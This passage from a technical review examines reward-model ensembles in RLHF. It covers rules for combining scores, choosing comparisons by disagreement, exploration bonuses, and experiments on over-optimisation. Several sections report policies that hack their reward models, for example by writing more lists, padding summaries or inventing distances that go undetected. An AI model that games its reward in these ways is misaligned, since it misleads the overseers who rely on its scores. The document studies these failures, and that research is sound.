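*RewardUQ* adopts the penalty on the sum and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the members' offsets may still diverge on unfamiliar ones. Coste and colleagues describe no step for aligning the offsets. Their members start from the same language model, which may keep the offsets similar, but their loss doesn't guarantee it.

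### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose the offsets are now aligned and five members score two responses to another prompt. Response A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and response B gets 0.5 from every member. In the table, m is the mean of the scores and s is their standard deviation.

| Rule | Combined reward | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Median | Middle score | 2 | 0.5 | A |
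| Worst-case optimisation (WCO) | Lowest score | −3 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − s | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO), λ = 0.5 | m − λs² | −1 | 0.5 | B |

A's squared deviations from the mean add up to 20. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members, which gives a variance of 4. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, which gives 5 and lowers A's UWO score to −1.5. With five members, the same λ therefore gives a 25% larger penalty when dividing by four instead of five.

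Which response is better depends on why one member gives A a low score. Four members may have learned to reward confident wording while the fifth penalises a factual error, or the fifth may have underrated a good answer. The median protects against up to two faulty members out of five, whichever way they err, but it stays high when only one member correctly gives a low score. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates the response, but a single mistaken low score can make it too low.

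The mean offers weaker protection. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2, so Coste and colleagues do not count it as a conservative rule. Averaging still helps when the members' errors are independent. If those errors also have the same standard deviation, averaging five members reduces it by 55%.

The rules that subtract a spread penalise disagreement whether the outlying scores are high or low. If response D gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, it has the same mean and variance as A, so UWO with λ = 0.5 again gives −1, although no member scored D below 0. The minimum gives 0. When the scores are roughly normally distributed, the minimum behaves much like the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The lowest of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below, so a larger ensemble makes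 the minimum stricter.

UWO also depends on the reward's scale. With λ = 0.1, response A scores 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6 and beats B's 0.5. If all the members' scores double, A's mean rises to 2 but its variance rises to 16, so A scores 0.4 and loses to B, which scores 1. Under the other rules, every combined score would double and the ranking would stay the same. A value of λ copied from another project may therefore penalise disagreement far too much or too little, even in best-of-n sampling, where the scale of a single reward model has no effect.

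### One formula behind three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that includes the mean, the minimum and UWO as special cases. Imagine an adversary who wants to make a response's reward as low as possible. The adversary may replace the equal weights 1/K of the K members with any weights qᵢ that add up to 1, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The response's reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

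r̃ = minimum over q of [Σ qᵢrᵢ + β · Σ qᵢ ln(K · qᵢ)].

To find the minimum, let C be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the members, and let qᵢ* = exp(−rᵢ/β) / (K · C). These weights add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = −β ln(K · qᵢ*) − β ln C, and putting this into the bracket turns it into

−β ln C + β · KL(q‖q*).

As in the derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty, the best choice makes the KL term zero. The adversary therefore chooses q*, and the reward is

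r̃ = −β · ln[average of exp(−rᵢ/β)].

In finance, this formula is the entropic risk measure.

The table below gives the results for the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. Its last column is the mean minus s²/(2β), which is exact for normally distributed scores.

| β | Adversary's weight on the lowest score | Entropic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
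| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | −2.84 | −19.00 |

Response B scores 0.5 at every β because the ensemble members agree on its score, so the entropic rule selects A if β is above about 4.8 and B if β is below that.

When β is very large, exp(−rᵢ/β) is close to 1 − rᵢ/β. The average over the ensemble is then close to 1 − m/β, whose logarithm is close to −m/β, so the reward approaches the mean m. When β is very small, the term with the lowest score outweighs the others. The average is at least 1/K times that term and at most the term itself, so the reward is at most β ln K above the lowest score. This gap disappears as β approaches zero, and maximising the reward becomes worst-case optimisation.

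If the scores are normally distributed with mean m and variance s², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp[−m/β + s²/(2β²)], and the entropic reward is m − s²/(2β). This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. For other distributions, the formula has further terms, the first of which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by 6β². The average cubed deviation is −12 for response A, which has one very low score, and +12 for response D, which has one very high score. At β = 1, the entropic reward is −1.42 for A and 0.22 for D, while UWO gives −1 for both.

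### When the normal approximation goes wrong

The entropic reward cannot fall below the lowest member's score, because any weighted average of the scores is at least that high and the adversary's penalty is never negative. The normal approximation can fall below it, because a normal distribution assigns some probability to rewards far below any member's score, and a small β lets the adversary concentrate on them. For response A, the approximation falls below −3 when β is below 0.5 (λ above 1).

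Hahami and colleagues consider a combined reward below every member's score unjustifiable when the distribution covers only the ensemble's scores. But if the true reward were a random draw from the same distribution as the scores of only five members, it would be lower than all five one time in six. A combined reward slightly below the lowest score can therefore be reasonable, though not one of −19 when the lowest score is −3.

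Extreme values like this arise easily when the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy share the same β. Hahami and colleagues share it for simplicity and recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default, though they note that the two settings have different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used KL weights such as 0.01 and values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5. With β = 0.01, the recommended λ would be 50, and response A would score −199. The exact entropic formula would give −2.98, practically the minimum. Sharing one β makes the method much more cautious than the UWO that Coste and colleagues tested. *A Unifying Lens* is purely theoretical and does not test whether this much caution helps in training.

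Uncertainty alone also doesn't justify a pessimistic rule. The objective in RLHF is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, so if the members' scores represented the uncertainty correctly, averaging them would give the best policy. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic rule, β · ln[average of exp(rᵢ/β)], from a different way of treating the reward as uncertain. At β = 1 it gives response A a score of 1.78, well above its mean of 1. A pessimistic rule needs some other justification, such as a strong aversion to bad outcomes or the suspicion that the members share errors. Optimising a policy for high scores will tend to lead it to those errors, and the spread of the members' scores understates them.

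### How well can five scores estimate a variance?

Even without shared errors, a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of its own variance. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative error of √[2/(K − 1)], where K is the number of members.

| Members | Relative error of the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 32% |

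With five members and a true variance of 1, the estimated variance falls between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. Under UWO with λ = 0.5, two equally uncertain responses could therefore receive penalties anywhere from 0.06 to 1.4 points. Longer policy training does not reduce this error, because the same five frozen networks give a response the same scores every time. The policy can learn to produce responses whose variance the ensemble happens to underestimate.

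The entropic formula has a different weakness, which is that its reward is too high on average in small ensembles. Five members rarely include the very low scores that matter most when β is small. Suppose the scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and β is 0.1. With unlimited members, the entropic reward would be −5. With five, it averages between −1.2 and −1.0, because the entropic reward stays within 0.16 of the lowest score.

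Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because five scores give an even poorer estimate of a distribution's shape than of its variance. This is sensible when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, but the approximation and the entropic reward are then nearly equal. When β is small, the entropic reward depends almost entirely on one member, and the approximation multiplies a badly estimated variance by a large number. Adding members reduces the sampling error in both.

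## Does disagreement help choose what to ask people and what to explore?

An ensemble can also help decide which comparisons to collect. If the reward models make different predictions about a pair of clips, a person's answer will be evidence against some of them, whereas an answer that they all predicted confidently provides little new information. Researchers call this active learning. A related method rewards the policy for behaviour on which the reward models disagree, so that this behaviour appears in later comparisons. Both methods favour disagreement, whereas rules such as UWO penalise it.

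### How the 2017 system picked its questions

Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and chose comparisons as follows:

1. The system draws pairs of clips at random from the policy's behaviour, ten times as many as the person will see.
2. Each reward model predicts which clip in each pair the person will prefer.
3. The system computes the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
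4. The person sees the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

The table compares the variance with two measures that later researchers tried. Entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the average predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. Entropy is highest when p is 50%. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

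| Three predictions | Entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the reward models all predict that people would split evenly, so one more answer would add little information. In the second row, their predictions differ, so it is unclear what people would choose. Entropy doesn't distinguish the two rows, but variance and mutual information are higher in the second.

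Three predictions give only a rough estimate of the variance, but even that can help. Suppose a tenth of the candidate pairs have four times the true variance of the rest, and the predictions are roughly normally distributed. If the system chose pairs at random, 10% of its questions would be about these high-variance pairs. Choosing the tenth with the highest estimated variance raises that share to about 49% with three reward models and about 64% with five. But the person's answers are more useful only if the reward models disagree most where they have most to learn.

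### What happened without the ensemble

Christiano and colleagues tested their system by changing one part at a time. They used 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robot task, and about 5,500 simulated labels and three runs for each Atari game. Two of the changes concerned the ensemble.

| Version | Choice of questions | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Highest variance | Average of three reward models |
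| Random queries | Random | Average of three reward models |
| No ensemble | Random | One reward model |

The random-queries version differs from the full method only in how it chooses questions, and from the no-ensemble version only in whether the policy's reward is an average. No version chose questions by disagreement and trained the policy on a single reward model, so the test cannot show whether choosing questions by disagreement helps more or less when the policy's reward is an average.

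Christiano and colleagues present the results as learning curves and say that choosing by variance made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe the same results as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. If that means 11 of the 15 tasks, a rule that was equally likely to help or hurt on each task would do at least that well about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the selection rule helps on average, and we can infer little from it about any particular task.

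Other choices about what to ask had clearer effects. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, as in the endless Pong games. On the robot tasks, comparing single steps instead of clips also did much worse, and getting the same results would have taken considerably more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a short clip, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to the length. They also tried removing the penalty on large network weights and keeping only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they draw no conclusion from that test.

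A year later, Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2017 system, went back to choosing clips uniformly at random. They report that using the ensemble's uncertainty estimates to choose clips was no better than random choice and slowed reward-model updates. They give no figures for this comparison, and most of their experiments also used expert demonstrations, which already give the reward model examples of useful behaviour.

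The slowdown mattered because Atari labels were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one run cost about $25. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would have saved only about $18 per run.

### Why it helps on some tasks and not on others

*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, an Oxford master's thesis (Clarke, 2019), tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results of 2017. It used simulated labels, and most experiments measured how many labels the system needed before the policy solved the task.

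Over 40 runs on CartPole, choosing questions by mutual information across an ensemble of five reward models did no better than choosing them at random. Using variance or entropy instead made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the ensemble with a single network that used dropout to vary its predictions. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch of labels helped, but it also helped when questions were chosen at random.

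The policy needed more labels when Clarke chose ten pairs at once than when Clarke chose one pair, retrained the reward models and then chose the next. Pairs with high disagreement often resemble each other. If ten candidate pairs all show the robot stumbling in the same way, the reward models may disagree about all ten, although one answer would be enough to resolve the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons at the start of each Atari run, so they may have wasted some labels on near-duplicates.

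Clarke also tested exact duplicates by adding 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 candidates. With random choice, about half the questions were then about that pair, and the results were much worse than without the copies. Choosing by mutual information was not significantly affected, because Clarke retrained the reward models after every answer, and they then agreed about the remaining copies. If Clarke had chosen all five questions of a round at once, all five might have been about the same pair.

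Active learning did no better than random choice on CartPole, even when it chose one question at a time. Clarke attributes this to the task being too easy. The policy needed only about 30 labels, and in an earlier study of image classification, choosing by uncertainty had shown no advantage before about 50. With so little data, the reward models' disagreement may reflect their random starting weights more than what they have left to learn.

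Active learning did better on a four-by-four grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a lava square. About 95% of a random policy's one-step clips earned nothing, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. Two clips chosen at random would therefore both earn nothing 90% of the time, and at least one would reach the goal 2% of the time. Choosing pairs by variance or mutual information solved the task with fewer labels than choosing them at random. A measure based only on the average prediction, which has the same weakness as entropy, did significantly worse than variance. Choosing ten pairs at once again did worse than choosing one at a time. These results come from only three runs.

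On the same grid, an ensemble seemed to do worse than a single reward model when questions were chosen at random for both. Earlier in the project, Clarke had found that ensembles performed poorly until each member's rewards were normalised separately. Clarke also had to discard a week of experiments on Acrobot, another standard control task, because some policies solved it with an untrained reward model.

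Clarke concludes that active learning should help when a task needs many labels and informative clips are rare but still appear among the candidates. Suppose the system draws 100 candidate pairs to choose ten questions for the person. If 2% of pairs are informative, the candidates contain two on average, and a good selection rule can find them. If only one pair in 10,000 is informative, the candidates contain one about 1% of the time, so no selection rule can help much. The system could draw more candidates, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of clips, so checking all of them soon becomes impractical.

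A small experiment with human labels also suggests that disagreement is more useful when there are more candidates to choose from. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each compared 100 pairs of routes through a simulated maze, and the reward models learned from 15 of the answers. Random choice did slightly better than disagreement when the system chose from one person's 100 answers, but slightly worse when it chose from all 600. Disagreement also consistently beat random choice on the full dataset, which had far more pairs. The researchers argue that a good selection rule matters more when there is more to choose from. However, the differences with human labels were small, and 15 labels may be too few for reliable uncertainty estimates.

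These people answered a fixed pool of questions because the researchers could not update the ensemble fast enough between questions. Clarke's remedy for near-duplicates, retraining after every answer, is therefore much easier with simulated labels than with a person waiting for the next question. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) use a remedy that requires less retraining. They choose a batch of pairs at once but use each recording at most once, so one strange flight cannot appear in several questions, although two separate flights can still show the same mistake.

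### Does the policy need the answer?

Even an accurate estimate of the reward model's uncertainty can lead to questions that do not help the policy. Suppose three reward models give probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 that a person would rather see a robot fall forwards than backwards, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 that the person would prefer one way of walking to another. The variance is almost nine times as high for the falls. But if the robot no longer falls, only the answer about walking could change which gait it learns.

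Christiano and colleagues say that one should ideally choose questions by their expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the policy. This is much harder to compute than a variance, because for each possible answer one would have to refit the reward model, estimate how the policy would change and judge the result. They left this to later work.

Asking about recent behaviour is a simple approximation. Merk and colleagues choose a third of their pairs by disagreement and a third at random. For the rest, they pair a flight recorded since the reward model's last update with an older one. Comparing these flights shows whether the policy is getting better or worse. It also helps the reward model score new behaviour, where it is most likely to be wrong. In the first round, Merk and colleagues choose every pair at random because the reward models have not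 learned anything yet, so their disagreement is meaningless.

Christiano and colleagues also gave recent behaviour more weight when training the reward model. In Atari they kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence after the policy changed. This could work against active learning if the reward models lose what they learned from older labels and begin to disagree about old behaviour again.

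### Language reward models

A good selection rule could save far more work with language models than in Atari. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work. They tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed, using the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

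Every reward model started from the same language model, with 417 million parameters, and had its own random output layer. Each learned from a random half of the selected comparisons, with double weight on each. To choose a comparison, the system drew 16 from a pool of about 93,000 and picked one, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried four rules:

- choose at random;
- choose the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
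- choose the comparison with the highest variance across the ensemble;
- pick one reward model at random and choose the comparison for which it predicts the highest reward (Thompson sampling).

None of the other rules did significantly better than random choice at predicting human preferences on new comparisons, over five runs.

Gleave and Irving suggest that choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 50% failed because of label noise. People almost all agree on some pairs of summaries and split nearly evenly on others. The rule favours the evenly split pairs, whose labels give the reward model the least information. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, so the reward models estimated fairly well how unpredictable each answer was overall, but they could not estimate how much of this came from their own lack of data.

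The variance should avoid this problem, because reward models that have learned that labellers are evenly split on a comparison should agree about it. To find out why the variance did not help, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the human comparisons and used it in place of the labellers. This model gave an exact probability for every answer, so they could measure the error in the ensemble's predictions. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the variance ranked the comparisons exactly by error. The correlation rose modestly with more reward models and with larger ones. Training each reward model on its own random sample made no significant difference.

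Gleave and Irving suspect that their reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their reward models disagreed more about the best summary when pretrained differently. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not use this disagreement to choose questions, so it is uncertain whether varied pretraining would have reduced the number of labels needed.

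There may also be a trade-off between label efficiency and disagreement. A reward model needs few labels if it stays close to a good pretrained model, but reward models that all stay close to the same pretrained model can't disagree much. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. That would be expensive, and smaller models might need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

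Similar reward models may not be the whole explanation. A correlation of 0.36 is weak but not useless. If the errors and variances were normally distributed, picking the highest variance out of 16 would select comparisons whose errors were on average about 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect ranking would give 1.77. The system should therefore have found somewhat more difficult comparisons than random choice did, at least in the settings with the highest correlation. But learning from a difficult comparison may not help much with others. Gleave and Irving mention that most comparisons in the dataset may be about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could do much better than random choice.

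Their test may also underestimate active learning. The system could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative. The test measured accuracy on ordinary summaries, without training a policy. In robot and Atari training, the policy keeps producing behaviour that the reward model has not seen, and labels for that behaviour are the most valuable. A fixed set of summaries does not contain the strange, high-scoring texts that a policy may learn to write, so the experiment could not test whether disagreement would have helped to find those texts and correct their scores.

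### Rewarding the policy for disagreement

A selection rule can only choose among behaviour the policy has already produced. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so simulated labels give it little to learn from. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labellers partly solved this problem by preferring clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking. The resulting policy did better than one that the same algorithm trained on the game's real score.

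Another solution is to change what the policy explores. Merk and colleagues first train the policy without any comparisons, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. The reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th most similar earlier situation. This encourages variety, but it rewards every kind of novelty alike, even where reward models would have no uncertainty.

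Once they have comparisons, they add a bonus for disagreement at each step:

reward = m + |X|, where X is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted rewards for that step. The bonus is random and averages √(2/π) · s, or about 0.8s. For the earlier example scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the policy receives a reward of about 2.6 on average, whereas UWO with λ = 0.5 gives −1.

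The two rules suit different situations. When people keep comparing new behaviour, the policy can safely try something the reward models may have overrated, at least in a simulator, because later comparisons can correct the mistake. When the reward model is frozen, there are no later comparisons to correct it, so a bonus for disagreement would push the policy towards the responses whose scores are least reliable.

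Because the bonus is never negative, it encourages the policy to prolong episodes that can end early, as any positive offset does. It can also lead the policy to prefer uncertain behaviour to behaviour known to be good. Multiplying the bonus by a number that shrinks towards zero during training could prevent this.

Normally, the bonus should also fade as new labels bring the reward models into agreement, but Merk and colleagues' training method works against this. They replace the Bradley–Terry formula with

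P(A preferred to B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]),

where m(A) and s(A) are the mean and standard deviation of clip A's total reward, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They obtain s(A)² by adding up the variances of the separate steps, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the reward models agreed perfectly, the formula would predict every choice with certainty. To predict that 73% of people will choose A, it needs a difference in means of about 0.61 times the combined standard deviation. The reward models therefore have to keep disagreeing about pairs on which people are divided, however many labels they see. Their disagreement then reflects label noise as well as missing data.

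Another term in the loss pulls the average standard deviation on the labelled clips towards a fixed target. Merk and colleagues added it because the reward models could otherwise converge on identical predictions. It also stops the average bonus on familiar behaviour from shrinking as labels accumulate. The bonus can still direct exploration if it is larger for unfamiliar behaviour, but its absolute size is a poor measure of how much the reward models have left to learn.

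Merk and colleagues tested these changes on a simulated two-legged walker with 1,000 simulated labels and three runs per version. The baseline, Preference PPO, has none of these changes. The table gives each version's best average reward and the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Best reward |
|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 |
| With the new preference formula | 778 ± 66 |
| With the formula and the disagreement bonus | 829 ± 56 |
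| With the formula, the bonus and resetting | 815 ± 43 |
| PPO trained on the true reward | 931 ± 12 |

Resetting means giving new random weights to the reward model that predicts the latest comparisons worst. It is meant to keep the ensemble varied, but here it slightly lowered the average reward. The bonus raised the average by 52 points, but there were only three runs and they differed widely, so the standard error of that gain is about 50 points and it could easily be due to chance. Better questions cannot explain any of the gains, because an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, states that all the methods in this experiment compared randomly chosen pairs.

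They also trained a simulated drone to fly repeated vertical loops. The complete method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, while Preference PPO reached 55.2%. This is a large improvement, but the complete method combines the new formula, the bonus and resetting, so the comparison does not show how much exploring where the reward models disagreed helped.

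The labels in this comparison came from the hand-written reward, which agreed with people's judgements of the flights only 60.7% of the time, so performance on that reward is a poor guide to whether people would like the flying. Merk and colleagues also trained a policy on 1,000 human comparisons and used it to fly loops with a real drone. Their method can evidently learn from people, but this flight does not show whether the disagreement bonus reduced the number of comparisons it needed.

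## Do ensembles stop the policy from exploiting the reward model?

Ensembles usually delay over-optimisation, and with simulated labels they have sometimes prevented it over the whole range tested. They offer little protection against errors that all members share. In early studies, Coste and colleagues found that cautious combination rules practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

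### With simulated labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with public models and data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labelled which response was better in pairs that the 1.4-billion-parameter starting policy had generated for 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds, and the policy optimised their mean score, their lowest score (WCO) or their mean score minus a penalty for variance (UWO).

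In the best-of-n tests, n went up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the starting policy. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, ensembles ended with a gold score about 30% higher than single reward models reached on average. With noisy labels the gain was about 75%, although the paper's abstract says up to 70%. Taking the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) did not. With clean labels, over-optimisation was hard to observe in this range, so those runs are weak evidence that an ensemble can prevent it.

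The percentages are also hard to interpret, because a gold score has no natural zero. An increase from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same improvement would be a gain of about 3%. Win rates avoid this problem. In the noisy best-of-n test, the ensembles beat the single reward models by gold score on about 58% of prompts (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for WCO and 58.2% for UWO), even though only the mean over-optimised.

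The rule mattered more under PPO. The table gives win rates against single reward models of the same size, all with noisy labels.

| Reward-model size | Optimisation | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging. With PPO, averaging the smallest reward models did no better than using one, and the variance penalty accounted for nearly all the gain. The benefit did not shrink as the reward models grew, and it was largest in the best-of-n test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy.

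Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced over-optimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a much lower gold score because the penalty held it too close to the starting model. Combining scores usually narrows their spread, which makes a given KL weight somewhat stronger, but this is unlikely to explain the 20-fold difference in weight.

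Further tests suggest that the result does not depend on carefully chosen settings. It held with 35% of labels reversed, and also when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Most reasonable values of λ, the weight on the variance, worked well. An ensemble of four members did noticeably better than one of three, but a fifth member added little.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's responses during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under UWO. With clean labels, the variance started much lower and almost tripled under the mean. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some members overrate. The small increase under UWO is weaker evidence, because UWO rewards the policy for keeping the variance low. A policy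 could also keep it low by finding responses that every member overrates equally.

Sample answers show the difference between the two kinds of error. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. The policies trained with WCO and UWO were less repetitive, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles to the east. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. Apparently, WCO and UWO reduced the repetition, but the reward models could not distinguish a correct distance from an invented one.

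### With human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. They trained the models for the first two tasks on human comparisons, and those for the third on labels that mark whether one text follows from another. They had 25 reward models for each task and model size, so they could compare ensembles whose members differed in the pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

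These reward models were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the best output. This is an example of underspecification, where the training data and method determine a model's behaviour on familiar examples but not on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will withstand optimisation. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n test, over-optimisation did not occur with the ensemble member that had the highest validation loss, but did occur with others that had lower losses.

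Training the policy widens these differences. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. A policy trained on one reward model moves towards outputs that model happens to score highly, and there is no reason to expect the other models to score the same outputs highly.

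Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models. The next table shows how often best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy, based on scores from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

| Task | Single | Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | Mean, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
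| Chatbot answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Taking the lowest score instead of the mean gave 88.3% and 79.2% with different pretraining seeds, so the more cautious rule did not help here. On summaries, the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models, whose scores probably vary more from seed to seed.

Under PPO, the ensembles made the most difference when the policy could move far from its starting point. The same larger reward model gave the following scores to chatbot policies trained on 220-million-parameter reward models.

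| KL weight | Single | Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | Mean, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three options gave almost the same result. As the penalty weakened, the single reward model failed first, then the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds lasted longest, but its score also fell when the penalty weight dropped from 0.05 to 0.025.

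Larger reward models were more robust, and with them the advantage of separate pretraining sometimes disappeared. On Reddit summaries with a KL weight of 0.01, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.37 and 2.36 when built from 3-billion-parameter reward models, while a single reward model of that size scored 1.73. With 770-million-parameter models, the ensemble with separate pretraining scored 2.04 and the other scored 1.56.

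A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, to choose between responses from the trained and starting policies. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority. Ensembles also did better on this test. But the first judge had evidently overrated the policies trained with PPO, because the PaLM 2 test showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as those policies moved further from the starting model.

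The researchers then looked for specific ways in which the trained policies had drifted away from the examples that people compared, and found five.

| Task | Changes during policy training |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | About half took the form of a list, against 8% in the comparison data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did a measure of copying from the post |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

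Averaging five separately pretrained reward models prevented none of these changes. The comparison data explain some of them. People slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more from the post, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. For news summaries, saying less is an easy way to avoid factual errors, so all the reward models rewarded it. This may be why ensembles gave only small gains on that task and the pretraining seed hardly mattered.

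The lists are more puzzling, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. But the five members had the same architecture, the same comparisons and pretraining text from the same collection, and changing a random seed changes none of these.

This test used only the mean. When the researchers trained a separate policy on each of the five members, list use rose to about 50% for three of them. The mean may simply have reflected this majority, and the experiment does not show whether using the lowest score would have prevented the increase.

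### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Gold model, with or without 25% reversed | People |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed |
| Judge of quality | The gold model that made the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
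| PPO training | 3,000 steps, in one test 10,000 | 20,000 steps |
| Search for reward hacks | A few sample answers | Five measured changes in the responses |

The labels are a likely reason for the difference. Reversing labels at random adds errors with no pattern, so members are unlikely to learn the same mistake from them. Human labels can contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for length, which every member trained on them will learn. The variety of the members cannot explain the difference, because the more optimistic study had the less varied ensembles.

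Coste and colleagues' results also depend on the gold model they used as a judge. It had learned from human preferences and may itself overrate long answers or lists. If a policy exploited that weakness, its gold score would rise, and this would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a second judge and measuring properties of the text directly.

Longer training may also have exposed more reward hacking, although Coste and colleagues' ensembles remained stable for 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty. The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both studies, ensembles did better than single reward models in most settings, but some over-optimisation remained under PPO when the KL penalty was absent or weak. Cautious rules helped most where the members' scores were noisy, as they were with reversed labels and small reward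 models.

### What no combination rule can correct

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and the members are equally reliable, then for J members

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

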